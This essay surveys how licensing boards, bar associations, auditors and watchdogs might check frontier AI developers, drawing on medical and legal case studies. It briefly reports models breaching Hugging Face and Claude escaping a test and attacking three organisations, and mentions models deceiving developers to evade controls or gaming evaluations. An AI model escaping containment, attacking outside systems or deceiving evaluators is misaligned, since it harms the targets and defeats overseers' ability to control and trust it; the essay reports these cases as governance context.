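# How professional bodies and civil society can check frontier AI developers

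## What gives an outside body power over a company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or SpaceX. These companies largely decide for themselves how to test a model for danger and when to release it, and outsiders learn about those decisions mainly from what the companies publish. In other fields, medical councils, bar associations, standards bodies and campaigning groups have at times constrained governments and large companies that they did not own and could not simply give orders to. Whether their methods can work on AI developers depends on where that power came from.

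### What developers claim about safety

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice meets some level of safety. Developers make most of these claims in safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". In biology and chemistry, "High" means that the model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical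 training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. The promise is fairly concrete about when the duty begins but vague about when it ends, and OpenAI itself will judge when the risk has become small enough.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. METR cites an early result in which OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models at its "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and it also published the result.

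Incident reports, in which a company admits that something went wrong, are more believable than reassurances because the company has something to lose by disclosing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But unless a law sets the timing and contents of these reports, the company chooses both.

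### The law so far

Until recently all of this was voluntary. Two American states and the European Union now require parts of it by law, and those laws are the context in which any outside body challenges a developer.

California's SB 53 applies most fully to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and follow a framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were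 reasonable and made in good faith. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

This makes a company's own promise enforceable against it. The weakness is that the company writes the promise. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the contents to the developer, who may change them at any time by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some developers have already loosened their frameworks.

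New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" and had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which she signed in March 2026, includes most of California's duties. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, and it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file.

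That last provision only loosely resembles a licence. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the act gives the office no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, places legal duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to compel compliance through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an escalating set of powers, starting with the power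 to demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), this evaluation can include access to source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry it out. Finally, the office can require changes, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
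|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General; the Financial Services office for disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The Financial Services office | AI Office |
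| Deadline for those reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is negligible. The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* rises with the company's size, and Christoph puts it above €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The same maximum applies to providers that withhold access, supply misleading information or break the main duties.

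A body that has such powers may not use them. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The summer's escapes are the first serious test of these powers. Stanciuc reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, was assessing the replies by early December, and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The act exempts research activities, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that breaks out of an internal test.

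The American laws might not cover those incidents. Both states define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers it learns in training), but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A hack that injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer. Congress could also override SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

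None of the three statutes requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. An Illinois law and the voluntary White House Accord have begun to address this gap.

### The kinds of outside body

Several kinds of organisation might hold a developer to its claims. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens to a company that ignores them.

A voluntary professional association has very little power over a company. Like other professional bodies, it is an organisation of practitioners that sets standards of competence and conduct for its members, but it has no legal power over who practises. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but both the member and their employer can go on writing software.

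A licensing board has legal power to grant, suspend or remove an individual's right to practise. That power also affects employers, because a hospital needs licensed doctors, and a company that has unlicensed people do work reserved by law for licence holders risks legal action for unlicensed practice. None of the three statutes above reserves AI model training for licence holders, so no board can use them to stop an engineer from doing it.

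Standards bodies write technical or management requirements that others may adopt or the law may cite. A company can ignore a standard without consequence until a customer or legislature attaches one. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a provider that complies with a European harmonised standard (one that a standards body has adopted at the Commission's request) is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows neither such a standard nor an approved code of practice has to persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate.

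An auditor examines a claim or practice against stated criteria and reports an opinion. If the client does not cooperate, the auditor can qualify the opinion, refuse to give one or resign. These responses threaten a company whose bank, regulator or stock exchange insists on a clean opinion, but not one that can dismiss the auditor and carry on, or that never hired one.

A watchdog group is a non-profit organisation that monitors companies or governments and publicises or contests what they do. It can publish its findings itself, but to do anything more it has to persuade someone else, such as a court, a minister or a newspaper's readers.

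An organisation can have more than one role. Some American state bars both represent and discipline lawyers, and METR runs tests with developers' cooperation while also publishing comparisons of their policies. This matters when the roles conflict, as they do when a critic needs the company's permission to see the evidence.

### Where the leverage comes from

The power to decide who may work in a profession is the hardest kind of leverage for a company to get around. An engineer who could lose her career for signing a false safety statement would have a reason to refuse that her employer could not easily override with a bonus or a threat. An outside body has this power only where the law restricts the work to licensed people.

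A body that certifies a company or its products has power only if others require the certificate, and how much depends on who they are. For example, if hospitals will not buy a device without the certificate, or insurers will not cover its maker, the certifier can delay the device's launch by withholding it.

Damaging information can give an outside body power over a company without any legal authority, but the body needs a source. California's SB 53 protects some employees who could be sources, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with authority to deal with it. In AGORA's text of the law, that list doesn't include watchdog groups or journalists. California and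 New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The public will get only an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Officials will therefore receive information from companies that outside groups will have to find for themselves.

To sue, a claimant needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, which usually requires having suffered some harm. A group that merely objects to a broken safety promise will often lack it. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue under it. However, California employees who suffer retaliation for a protected report can sue and recover legal fees if they win. Both acts also leave other laws intact, so anyone who meets the requirements of consumer-protection or injury law can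 still bring a claim under it.

Most civil society groups get their power from influencing other people. SB 53 is an example. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other trade groups opposed it unless it was amended. The sponsors had no authority over any AI company, but they helped create a duty that the state can now enforce. They can't take all the credit, since a leading developer also supported the bill.

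Pressure from customers, insurers and investors is a less proven source of power. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how insurance, procurement and investors could make developers accept audits. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, runs a non-profit that promotes such audits, so he has an interest in the argument. The mechanism is still plausible, because a large buyer can refuse a contract without waiting for a new law.

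### Five questions for judging a method

A method that worked on doctors or carmakers may have relied on conditions that AI lacks. Five questions help to find out.

1. Does the body control something the company needs? A licence, a certificate and access to a market all qualify. The Commission controls access to the European market, whereas a watchdog group controls nothing of the kind and has to borrow its force from someone who does.

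2. Can it see the evidence? Published frameworks and system cards are summaries, and the state laws let developers redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Access alone may also fall short. Rozenshtein and Brundage speak of a "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and behaved better during them. An evaluator of AI has to worry about deception in the same way.

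3. Is it paid and appointed independently? The two halves of this question can come apart. Large developers will pay the running costs of New York's new office, but they cannot choose its staff or take their business elsewhere. An evaluator whom a developer selects and can drop is in a weaker position even if the fee is small. The danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

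4. Is there a clear standard to judge by? Anyone can check whether a company published its framework on time. Whether risks are "sufficiently minimized" is a matter on which two competent experts could disagree in good faith, and a company can always find the expert who agrees with it.

5. Must anyone act on the findings? New York's office must review the incident reports that developers send, but it *may* review those from members of the public. In Brussels a Commission official told Tech Policy Press, for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office would monitor concerns that citizens raise, which is some way short of a duty to answer them. A licensing board can act on its own findings. For a body that controls nothing the company needs, everything turns on whether somebody else will.

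## When have medical councils constrained the powerful, and when have they failed?

Medical councils, called state medical boards in the United States, license many doctors who work for governments and large institutions. They have seldom used that authority against anyone powerful. The best-documented attempts by councils and other professional bodies involved executions, a death in police custody and military interrogation, and the results varied widely.

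### How a board disciplines a doctor

The process usually starts with a complaint from a patient, a relative, a colleague, a hospital or the police. In July 2026, for example, Tony Carruthers's sister complained to Tennessee's health department about the doctor involved in the state's failed attempt to execute her brother, the Memphis Flyer reported.

Medical board staff first check whether a complaint falls within the board's powers, and many complaints go no further. In 2004, four opponents of the death penalty complained to Kentucky's board that Governor Ernie Fletcher, a licensed physician, had breached medical ethics by signing a death warrant. The board dismissed the complaint because Fletcher had acted as governor and not as a doctor, according to *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (Alper, 2009). If a complaint passes this check,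 investigators collect records, interview witnesses and often ask another doctor to judge the conduct against accepted practice.

If the evidence is strong enough, the board brings formal charges, which the doctor can contest at a hearing. Many cases end earlier, in a negotiated settlement called a consent order. Tennessee's board approved one in January 2026 for a cardiologist who admitted faking a cancer diagnosis. He surrendered his licence and waived his rights to a hearing and judicial review, according to The UC Now's *Former CRMC Doctor Surrenders License, Admits Lying* (2026).

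Sanctions range from a reprimand to probation, suspension and loss of the licence. American boards report serious sanctions to a federal databank that hospitals and other states' boards consult, which makes it hard for a doctor to start again in another state. A sanctioned doctor can appeal to a court, which usually reviews whether the board followed the law and had enough evidence rather than retrying the case. Some governments have also gone to court to challenge a board's authority altogether.

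All this gives a doctor a reason to disobey an employer's order that her profession forbids. A prison can dismiss her for refusing, but the board can stop her from practising anywhere if she obeys. She can also tell her superiors that she has no choice, which is easier than telling them they are wrong.

The effect grows when the same rule binds everyone with the skill, because an employer refused by one doctor cannot turn to another. The employer then has to change plans, find a doctor willing to break the rule, or do without one.

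### How often boards act

Even against ordinary misconduct, boards use their powers sparingly. Public Citizen, an American consumer group and longtime critic of the boards, calculated that between 2017 and 2019 Kentucky's board took 2.29 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while the District of Columbia's took 0.29. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to vary eightfold between places, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the boards.

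A low rate of discipline could still mean that few doctors deserve punishment, so a better test is how state boards treat doctors whom hospitals have already disciplined. In 2011 Public Citizen identified 10,672 doctors whose clinical privileges (permission to treat patients at a particular hospital) a hospital had revoked or restricted since 1990. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them, or 55%.

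Britain's Shipman Inquiry, led by the judge Janet Smith, looked for the reasons behind this kind of leniency. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and the inquiry identified 215 victims. In 1976 he had been convicted of forging prescriptions to get an opioid for himself, and the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had only sent him a warning letter. Nobody then had reason to suspect murder, so the letter is weak evidence that the council could have stopped him. Smith found more broadly in 2004 that the council had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, partly because members elected by other doctors had great influence over it. Later reforms ended those elections, gave half the seats to lay members and moved hearings to a tribunal service that operates separately from the council's investigators.

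Many American boards still give practitioners most of the seats. Under North Carolina's medical practice law, the governor fills one group of five seats, only one of which is for a member of the public. Practitioners know what good practice is, but they may also sympathise with the colleague they are judging.

### Lethal injection

American states that execute prisoners by injection need medical skill. In the common three-drug method, the first drug anaesthetises the prisoner, the second paralyses him and the third stops his heart. If the first drug fails, he may feel severe pain while unable to move or cry out. Prisoners' lawyers have therefore argued that this method is constitutional only if trained staff monitor the anaesthesia. States have replied that they cannot get such staff because medical ethics forbids them to take part.

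The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980. The most it can do is expel a member, and only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to it when Alper wrote. Its position still influenced individual doctors. In February 2006 a federal judge told California to change its drugs or have an anaesthesia expert present at the execution of Michael Morales. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend, then withdrew hours beforehand when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. The state could not find a medical professional to administer the different drugs, and it called off the execution. California has executed nobody since, although later litigation and a governor's moratorium in 2019 are also reasons for that.

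No board had threatened those two doctors, but in January 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took an active part in executions, and for a time the threat worked. State law required a physician at executions, so the board said it would not punish a doctor just for attending. A doctor who monitored vital signs, chose injection sites, started intravenous lines or gave technical advice would risk discipline. In February the state adopted a procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's vital functions. On 6 March the prison department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no physician would take the risk. The court cancelled the execution, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

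The department sued the board the same day. The trial judge held that a 1909 law requiring a physician to certify the execution overrode the board's policy, as American Medical News (2007) reported. In May 2009 the state's supreme court agreed by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the legislature had both written the death-penalty law and created the board, so letting the board punish participation would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly".

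The board lost, but executions did not resume. North Carolina's last execution was in August 2006, and sources disagree about how much the board contributed to the gap. The Clearinghouse attributes it to "unrelated reasons". The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, says the board's policy started the halt but attributes its length to a 2009 law that let prisoners challenge death sentences for racial bias. More than 100 of those claims were still pending in 2025, and court orders from 2014 and 2019 prevent the state from scheduling executions until the courts resolve them and the disputes over lethal injection. According to the UNC School of Government, there was also a separate dispute during the board's case over who had to approve the execution procedure. The board's threat stopped one execution and probably delayed others for about two years, by which time another legal obstacle was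 emerging.

North Carolina's legislators have since tried to make doctors less necessary for executions. The Assembly reports that a 2015 act dropped the requirement that a licensed physician oversee them. A 2025 law lifted the ban on electrocution and lethal gas and requires officials to find another method if injection is unavailable.

Elsewhere, medical boards have mostly not intervened when doctors take part in executions. Alper found in 2009 that no American board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection. Only seven death-penalty states wrote the American Medical Association's ethics into their own medical codes, and in one of them, Tennessee, the board adopted those ethics only where they did not conflict with state law. In California and Georgia, doctors sued to have participating colleagues disciplined, but lost. Some states passed "safe harbour" laws that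 forbid boards to punish doctors for taking part.

From 15 February 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists but does not license them, could revoke the certificate of anyone who took part in a lethal injection. The board takes no position on the death penalty itself, as it explains in *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). A doctor who loses the certificate can still legally practise, but most hospitals require their anaesthesiologists to have one, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that collects data on executions. "It sure will deter me," one doctor told the Washington Post, in a remark that Cook quotes. The North Carolina ruling would not obviously apply to this board, because no legislature created it.

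It is hard to know how many anaesthesiologists the rule has kept away, since many states conceal who works at executions. The rule doesn't constrain doctors who don't need the certificate. In Missouri, Alan Doerhoff oversaw more than 50 executions, although two hospitals had revoked his privileges, according to the ABA Journal's *Laws Shield Executioners*. A federal judge eventually barred him after he admitted sometimes giving less sedative than the state's guidelines required.

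Tennessee had a similar problem in May 2026, when it tried to execute Tony Carruthers. Medical staff placed one intravenous line but could not place the required backup. The state's contracted doctor, Mark Fowler, then failed to insert a central line, which goes into a deep vein in the chest. Fowler had an active licence but no hospital privileges, and he had last placed a central line in 2013, the Nashville Scene reported. Dozens of doctors and nurses wrote to the governor that such failures were the "predictable result" of relying on people willing to set their ethics aside, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station. They asked the state to redesign executions so that no medical professional took part.

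The governor refused at first, and Tennessee executed another man in August. Then a second prisoner, Christa Pike, survived an attempted lethal injection, and the governor called off executions for the rest of the year (Stephenson, 2026, *Another Botched Execution*). The doctors' refusal did not directly force that decision, but it may have contributed by leaving the state to recruit from a small and poorly qualified pool.

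That possibility is also the basis of the main argument against refusal. If executions will go ahead anyway, a skilled doctor who stays away may leave the prisoner to suffer at the hands of an unskilled one. Alper doubts that boards should intervene against doctors who take part to relieve pain. Two ethicists made a related case against the anaesthesiologists' rule in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), arguing that private associations may expel participants but that taking away their certification goes too far. The anaesthesiologists' board answers that participation damages medicine itself, because patients must never confuse an operating room with a death chamber. The disagreement is partly about what the state will do if no competent doctor comes forward. California stopped executions, while Missouri and Tennessee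 carried on with whoever was willing.

Doctors' refusal to take part has not ended executions nationally. At one point, 16 of the 38 states that then had the death penalty had put executions on hold, mostly over lethal injection, and doctors were at the centre of the dispute in several of them, according to Relias Media's *Doctors at executions*. Yet Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) reported that the country executed 47 people in 2025, the most since 2009. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) had counted another 39 by 19 November, all by lethal injection.

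### The doctors who treated Steve Biko

The state stopped a North Carolina board that tried to act, while South Africa's medical council under apartheid did not want to act.

Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness Movement, suffered a head injury during a police interrogation in Port Elizabeth on 7 September 1977. Two government doctors, Ivor Lang and Benjamin Tucker, examined him while he lay naked and manacled to a metal grille, and at first they disregarded clear signs of brain injury. On 11 September Tucker recommended sending him to a local hospital, but gave way when the police refused. They drove Biko 1,200 kilometres to Pretoria on the floor of a Land Rover, with no medical staff or records, and he died there the next day. This account comes from the *TRC Final Report* of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, South Africa's official inquiry into apartheid-era abuses.

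Licensing ought to help a doctor in Tucker's position stand firm. He had given the right medical advice before he backed down, and he could have told the police that approving the journey would end his career, but he had little reason to believe it would. *Steve Biko* (2024) reports that the magistrate at the inquest found no proof that anyone's criminal act had caused the death, but sent the evidence about three doctors to the South African Medical and Dental Council. The council took about two and a half years to respond, and in June 1980 it declined to discipline any of them. The country's medical association backed the council and implied that doctors who wanted the case reopened had political motives.

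Those doctors persisted after the council rejected a petition for a new inquiry in February 1982, saying that no new evidence had emerged, according to South African History Online's *The Pretoria Supreme Court orders for an inquiry into the doctors' treatment*. Six doctors then took the council to court. On 30 January 1985 the Pretoria Supreme Court ordered the council to hold a full inquiry because it had found prima facie evidence of misconduct, meaning enough to call for an answer from Lang and Tucker.

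The council found both men guilty that year. It struck Tucker off the register but reinstated him some years later. It gave Lang a three-month suspension but did not put it into effect, so he kept practising. The health department then promoted him to Tucker's old post as chief district surgeon in Port Elizabeth.

The case did very little to check the police. The council had no authority over them, and other government doctors could see from Lang's promotion that their employer would look after them. The critics did establish that a court could make a reluctant council do its job, but this took eight years, wide publicity at home and abroad, and colleagues willing to sue their own regulator.

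### Psychologists at Guantánamo

The American Psychological Association is a voluntary body that writes the main ethics code for American psychologists. In 2002 it revised the code to let psychologists follow the law or a governing authority's orders when they could not reconcile these with the code. In 2005 a task force it had appointed concluded that psychologists could ethically help with national security interrogations, such as those at the American military prison at Guantánamo Bay. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

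In 2006, by contrast, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association both ruled out doctors' direct participation in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer psychologists to psychiatrists as advisers to interrogators, so the doctors' refusal shifted the work to another profession.

Many psychologists objected, and in 2008 they won a members' vote against working at sites that violated international law unless they worked for the detainees or an independent third party. The association's leaders did not make this restriction an enforceable part of the ethics code. After new allegations in 2014, the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In a July 2015 report, he concluded that senior officials, including the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's guidance no stricter than the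 department's own, and that they had wanted to please the department because it was a major employer of psychologists. Some of those he criticised rejected his findings and sued for defamation. If he was right, this was a plain case of capture, because the people who wrote the rule had coordinated it with the institution it was meant to restrain.

In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking any part in national security interrogations. The New York Times reported that by the end of the year the general responsible for Guantánamo had ordered psychologists withdrawn from a wide range of work with detainees, and that Pentagon officials gave the new rule as the reason. The association could not revoke anyone's licence. But many state boards apply its ethics code, and the military requires its psychologists to be licensed,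 so a military psychologist who broke the rule might lose the licence the job required.

This is unusually direct evidence that a professional rule changed what a military did. But the change came very late, when the worst abuses were more than a decade old and the prison held little more than a hundred people. It also reduced detainees' access to psychological treatment, and in 2018 the association's council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists provide it again. State boards never stepped in. New York's licensing authority, for example, declined to investigate an army psychologist over his role in an interrogation at Guantánamo, reasoning that the work was not the practice of psychology.

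### Three conditions for success

Refusal works best when the powerful actor needs a scarce skill and can't substitute for it. California needed anaesthesia professionals at short notice and found none. Tennessee needed only one willing doctor, and the Pentagon could turn to a neighbouring profession with looser rules. Frontier AI developers also depend on specialists who are hard to replace, so a joint refusal by their engineers could have some effect. But an engineer who refuses today risks her job, while a colleague who takes over the work risks nothing. Proposals to license AI engineers would have to correct that imbalance.

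The rule also has to be specific enough that a person under pressure can tell when she would be breaking it. North Carolina's board listed forbidden acts down to the choice of an injection site, and the prison department could not find anyone to perform them. The psychologists' 2005 task force asked members to keep interrogations safe, legal, ethical and effective, a standard that almost any participant could believe he was meeting. In AI, a duty to "develop models responsibly" would be too vague in the same way, but a ban on signing a safety claim without having seen the test results would be specific enough.

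Finally, courts and legislatures must leave the rule in place. Boards are vulnerable because they often get their powers from the same state that wants the forbidden work done. Private certifiers, such as the anaesthesiologists' board, are less vulnerable. Courts can also make a council act, as they did over Biko, but only within existing law. The South African judges ordered the council to investigate conduct that was already a disciplinary offence, whereas the doctors who sued in Georgia and California wanted colleagues punished for work that state law allowed.

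## How have lawyers' professional duties checked powerful clients?

Large companies and governments find it hard to do without lawyers, because much of what they want to do requires a lawyer to sign a filing, give an opinion or argue in court. Legal scholars therefore describe lawyers as gatekeepers, meaning professionals who are paid to help a client but can hold up its plans by refusing.

### Paid by the client, answerable to the court

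A lawyer owes her client loyalty, competent work and confidentiality, but she also has duties that the client cannot waive. She may not lie to a judge, offer evidence she knows to be false, or help a client commit a crime or fraud. If the client insists, she has to withdraw. State courts adopt these rules, mostly following models from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body that cannot discipline lawyers. The courts can disbar a lawyer who breaks the rules, which takes away her right to practise for any client.

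Lawyers can check a client most effectively when someone other than the client requires their approval. For example, investment banks selling a company's new shares normally want a letter from a law firm confirming that it has seen nothing to suggest the prospectus is misleading. If the firm refuses, the sale stalls. Without such a requirement, a client who dislikes one lawyer's advice can look for another lawyer.

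Lawyers can also help a client hide information. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that American tobacco companies' lawyers had helped steer scientific research and had used attorney-client privilege to conceal unwelcome results.

### Reporting up the ladder after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. That August, an employee, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman about the accounts. The company asked its regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the deals in question. The firm advised that a wider investigation was unnecessary.

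Congress responded with section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The section required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to make lawyers report evidence of serious wrongdoing to a company's senior officers. If the officers did not respond properly, the lawyers had to report it to the directors (SEC, *Final Rule*, 2003). The SEC adopted the resulting rule, known as Part 205, on 23 January 2003 (SEC, 2003).

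Part 205 covers lawyers who represent an "issuer", broadly a company with publicly traded securities, in dealings with the SEC, including by advising on documents they know the company will file. These lawyers must report evidence of a material violation, which means a breach of securities law, of the duties that directors and officers owe the company, or something similar. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* sets out the threshold, which is credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for "a prudent and competent attorney not to conclude" that a material violation is reasonably likely. The double negative favours the lawyer, because one who sees no violation and stays quiet has not broken the rule if sensible lawyers could read the evidence differently.

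Otherwise, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the lawyer to report immediately to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into the matter and, unless he reasonably believes there is no violation, get the company to make an "appropriate response".

The obvious response to evidence of a violation is to stop it and repair the damage. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also lets the company, with its directors' consent, have a lawyer review the evidence. The company can then follow the lawyer's recommendations, or rely on the lawyer's advice that it has a "colorable" (at least arguable) defence. The defence option is generous to the company, since a good law firm can find an arguable defence for most things.

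If the lawyer who reported the problem gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. If the directors do nothing either, she must explain to them why she thinks their response is inadequate, after which her duty to report ends. In some circumstances she may, but does not have to, go to the SEC without the company's consent, mainly to prevent or repair substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of a subordinate attorney*, a junior lawyer need only tell the lawyer who supervises her.

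The SEC originally proposed a further step, known as "noisy withdrawal". As Mondaq's *Client Advisory SEC Adopts Rule on Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* describes it, a lawyer whose warnings got no appropriate response would have had to stop representing the company, notify the SEC that she had left for "professional" reasons, and disown the filings concerned. This would have shown the SEC which company and filings to examine without requiring her to describe the misconduct.

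Bar associations and law firms objected that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to alert the government, so lawyers would hear about fewer problems in time to fix them. The SEC sought further comment on the idea and on an alternative under which the company would have reported the lawyer's departure. It never adopted either version.

The SEC can censure lawyers or bar them from practising before it, but it has rarely punished one for failing to report up the ladder. In a 2022 speech Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued that the agency had left much of section 307's mandate unfulfilled. The rule may still be useful, because a report that persuades a company to correct a filing stays confidential and outsiders rarely learn of it. But a lawyer who must choose between angering her employer and breaking the rule has had little reason to fear the SEC.

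### The lawyers of the 2020 election

State bar authorities have been more ready to act against lawyers who lied in public. After losing the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump spent weeks trying to overturn the result. The American Constitution Society's *Trump Attorneys' Ethics Violations Require State Bar Action* (2025) quotes a book that reports him complaining that December, "I have nothing but lawyers that stop me on everything." Other lawyers were more willing to help him.

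On 24 June 2021 a New York state appeals court suspended Rudolph Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer and a former mayor of New York City, from practising law. It did so without a full hearing because it considered him an immediate threat to the public. The court found that he had made false statements about the 2020 election to courts, legislators and the public, including a claim that Pennsylvania had counted hundreds of thousands more postal ballots than it had sent out. It disbarred him on 2 July 2024, and the District of Columbia's highest court also disbarred him that September.

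California took longer to act against John Eastman, a law professor who had argued that the vice president could reject certified electoral votes. The States United Democracy Center, an advocacy group, filed a complaint in 2021, according to its *Former Trump Attorney John Eastman Disbarred in California*. In March 2024 a State Bar Court judge found him culpable on 10 of 11 charges of dishonesty and other misconduct. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Court Hearing Judge Recommends John Eastman's Disbarment* explains that her ruling also barred him from practising in the state within days, while the case went on.

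A three-judge panel upheld her recommendation in June 2025. On 15 April 2026, more than four years after the complaint, the state's supreme court disbarred Eastman without an opinion or recorded dissent, according to At the Lectern's *California Supreme Court disbars President Trump's lawyer, John Eastman* (2026). Eastman told the Daily Journal that the order violated his right to free speech (*John Eastman to appeal state Supreme Court's disbarment decision*, 2026). The US Supreme Court's docket page, *John C. Eastman, Applicant v. State Bar of California* (2026), shows that he had until 12 September to ask the justices to hear the case.

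Not every bar succeeded. In 2023 a Texas judge threw out the state bar's disciplinary case against Sidney Powell, another lawyer who had filed election lawsuits. An appeals court agreed in 2024 that the bar had not produced enough evidence.

The discipline came too late to affect the election dispute, since Congress had certified the result in January 2021, more than five months before the first suspension. Lawyers' duties had a quicker effect in court, where a judge could ask questions. Giuliani alleged widespread fraud in public, but he conceded "This is not a fraud case" when a federal judge in Pennsylvania pressed him in November 2020.

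Trump pardoned Giuliani and Eastman in November 2025, but their professional sanctions remained in force because a presidential pardon covers federal offences and does not restore a state law licence.

Some lawyers also stopped the effort from inside the government. Jeffrey Clark, then an assistant attorney general, drafted a letter alleging irregularities in Georgia's election and urged his superiors at the Justice Department to send it to state officials. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, rejected the idea, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Fox*. Both men could have lost their law licences, but they may have refused only because they thought the letter was false. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the threat of bar discipline restrains lawyers.

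Clark's case is still open. The District of Columbia's disciplinary counsel charged him in June 2022, and a board recommended disbarment in July 2025. Before the local court of appeals made a final decision, the Justice Department sued to stop the proceedings.

### The Justice Department against the bars

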